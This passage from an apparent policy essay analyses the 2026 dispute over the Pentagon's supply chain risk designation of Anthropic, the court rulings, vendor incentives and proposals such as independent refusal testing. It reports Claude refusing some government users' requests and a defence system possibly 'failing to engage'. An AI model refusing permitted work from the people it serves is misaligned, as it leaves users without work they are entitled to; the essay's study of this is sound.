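The department argues that soldiers have to know what their equipment will do. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, accepted that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. He could point to Claude's refusal of some requests from government users, and to a disagreement between Anthropic and the department about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation overseas. Michael also told the California court that, according to Anthropic, the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. If his account is accurate, it is the strongest evidence for the department, because nobody could plan an operation around such a call.

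Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who backed the department in the appeals court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin paid too little attention to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on.

Other evidence in Lin's order weakens the department's case. The refused requests came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Once a model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Amodei had also told the department that he had no objection to the overseas operation.

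The majority answered that Anthropic didn't need access later, because it could build its restrictions in beforehand. The two courts seem to disagree about this fact. Lin described the usage policy for the department as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war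 zone without protection could be a supply chain risk too. A court could probably distinguish that case because the logistics company hasn't changed how a product works, but a software company that disables a dangerous feature would have a harder time making that argument.

On 20 October, seventeen former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk, they warned that companies can't keep a commitment to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation. It is too early to know whether this prediction will come true.

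Nobody in the case disputes that the department could have bought from someone else. If it had simply declined to renew, Anthropic would have lost its own contract. The designation also made other companies stop using Claude in their work for the department, and the measures that Lin blocked would have gone much further.

### What other vendors could learn from the case

The heaviest penalty in this dispute followed a refusal to accept a contract term, not a failed safety test. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", though this is the company's own estimate and includes the effects of the wider ban. If it lost $2 billion in sales and only a fifth of that was profit, it would lose $400 million in profit. By the earlier estimate, only about $250 million would depend on a vendor's safety effort under a contract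 worth $200 million a year. A developer dealing with the government would therefore reasonably worry more about its own terms of use than about its testing.

Vendors could also conclude that the government's terms don't last. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a Top Secret clearance and officials praised Claude. The two-year agreement was about eight months old when the designations came. If other vendors now expect a 10% chance each year of losing their contracts for reasons other than their safety record, they need the same extra 2.5 a year as vendors whose buyer sometimes leaves for a cheaper rival, even if the government never does anything like this again.

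The risk of public advocacy depends on which court is right. If the majority in Washington is right, the department acted because Anthropic rejected an essential term, and a vendor that accepts the standard terms can still argue for AI safety in public. If Lin is right, a vendor could be punished for making that argument.

One case can't show whether the department discourages reliability work in general. The department didn't penalize anyone for testing too thoroughly, and it tests new Claude models itself before using them. Anthropic could also afford to lose more than most vendors. It raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. A small vendor with the same objections would probably have given in quietly, leaving no court record. To find out whether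 the former officials are right, researchers would have to compare the safeguards of defence vendors and purely commercial ones before and after March 2026.

The government didn't find Anthropic easy to drop, either. According to a CNBC report repeated by Freedom Bunker, the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. By April, other parts of the government were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with advanced cybersecurity skills. A vendor could infer that a good enough product protects it from much of what the government threatens, which would also weaken threats over safety.

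### Making the promises last

An agency can start by publishing the formula it will use to judge vendors. A new official can then apply the same formula as a predecessor, and vendors can challenge an award that doesn't follow it. An agency buying AI should also publish, before vendors spend money on a bid, the uses it will insist on. Hegseth did this in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, which required an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services. Whatever the merits of the term, future vendors know about it and can choose not to bid. Anthropic, by contrast, had built up its business with the department under different terms.

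Published criteria last only until someone rewrites them. Acea's new managers dropped its formula 13 months after the first rated auction.

A multi-year contract is harder for the buyer to abandon, but it also protects a careless vendor, which is why two-year contracts raised the necessary margin in the running example. A better commitment would depend on the vendor's record. Suppose the buyer that drops careful vendors 30% of the time promises to pay 22.2, the full value of the contract at the minimum margin, to any vendor it drops despite a clean record. The necessary rent falls from 12.7 back to 3.2. The buyer should expect to pay another 5.7 a year in today's money to vendors it drops this way, which brings the total to 8.9.

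American federal contracts, however, usually let the government end them for its own convenience. It then pays for work already done but not for the profit the vendor expected on the rest. A legislature might also object to paying a company $22 million to leave. And, as with a bond, the agency would save money by finding fault with the vendor's record, so someone outside the agency should judge that record.

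Independent evaluators could do that, and they might also have narrowed the Anthropic dispute. Lin noted that the department didn't explain in its record why testing before deployment couldn't reveal hidden biases. An outside team could have given 1,000 realistic military requests to Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, and counted the refusals. If there had been none, the department could have been about 95% confident that the true refusal rate was below 0.3%, provided the requests resembled those in real operations.

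This might not have satisfied the judges in the majority. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that the model would still be "unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A test also can't settle whether a vendor may forbid its customer to use autonomous weapons. But it can keep evidence about reliability separate from that argument, so that a vendor that loses the argument still gets credit for careful work. The evaluators would need a budget and terms of office that don't depend on the officials who choose the vendors.

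Courts can stop a government from punishing a vendor outside the contract, but they can't easily make it keep buying. Lin's March order expressly left the department free to switch to other providers. That order came 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the two main rulings took five to seven months. The department also failed to follow the required steps before the designation, and the appeals court treated that failure as harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. If that part of the ruling stands, a vendor can't count on a hearing before it loses the business.

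If stricter review makes officials expect to defend every non-renewal in court, they will overlook more bad signals, much as American evaluators inflated ratings to avoid disputes. Courts would probably help most by closely reviewing penalties that extend beyond the agency's own purchases and, for ordinary non-renewals, checking only whether the agency followed its published criteria.
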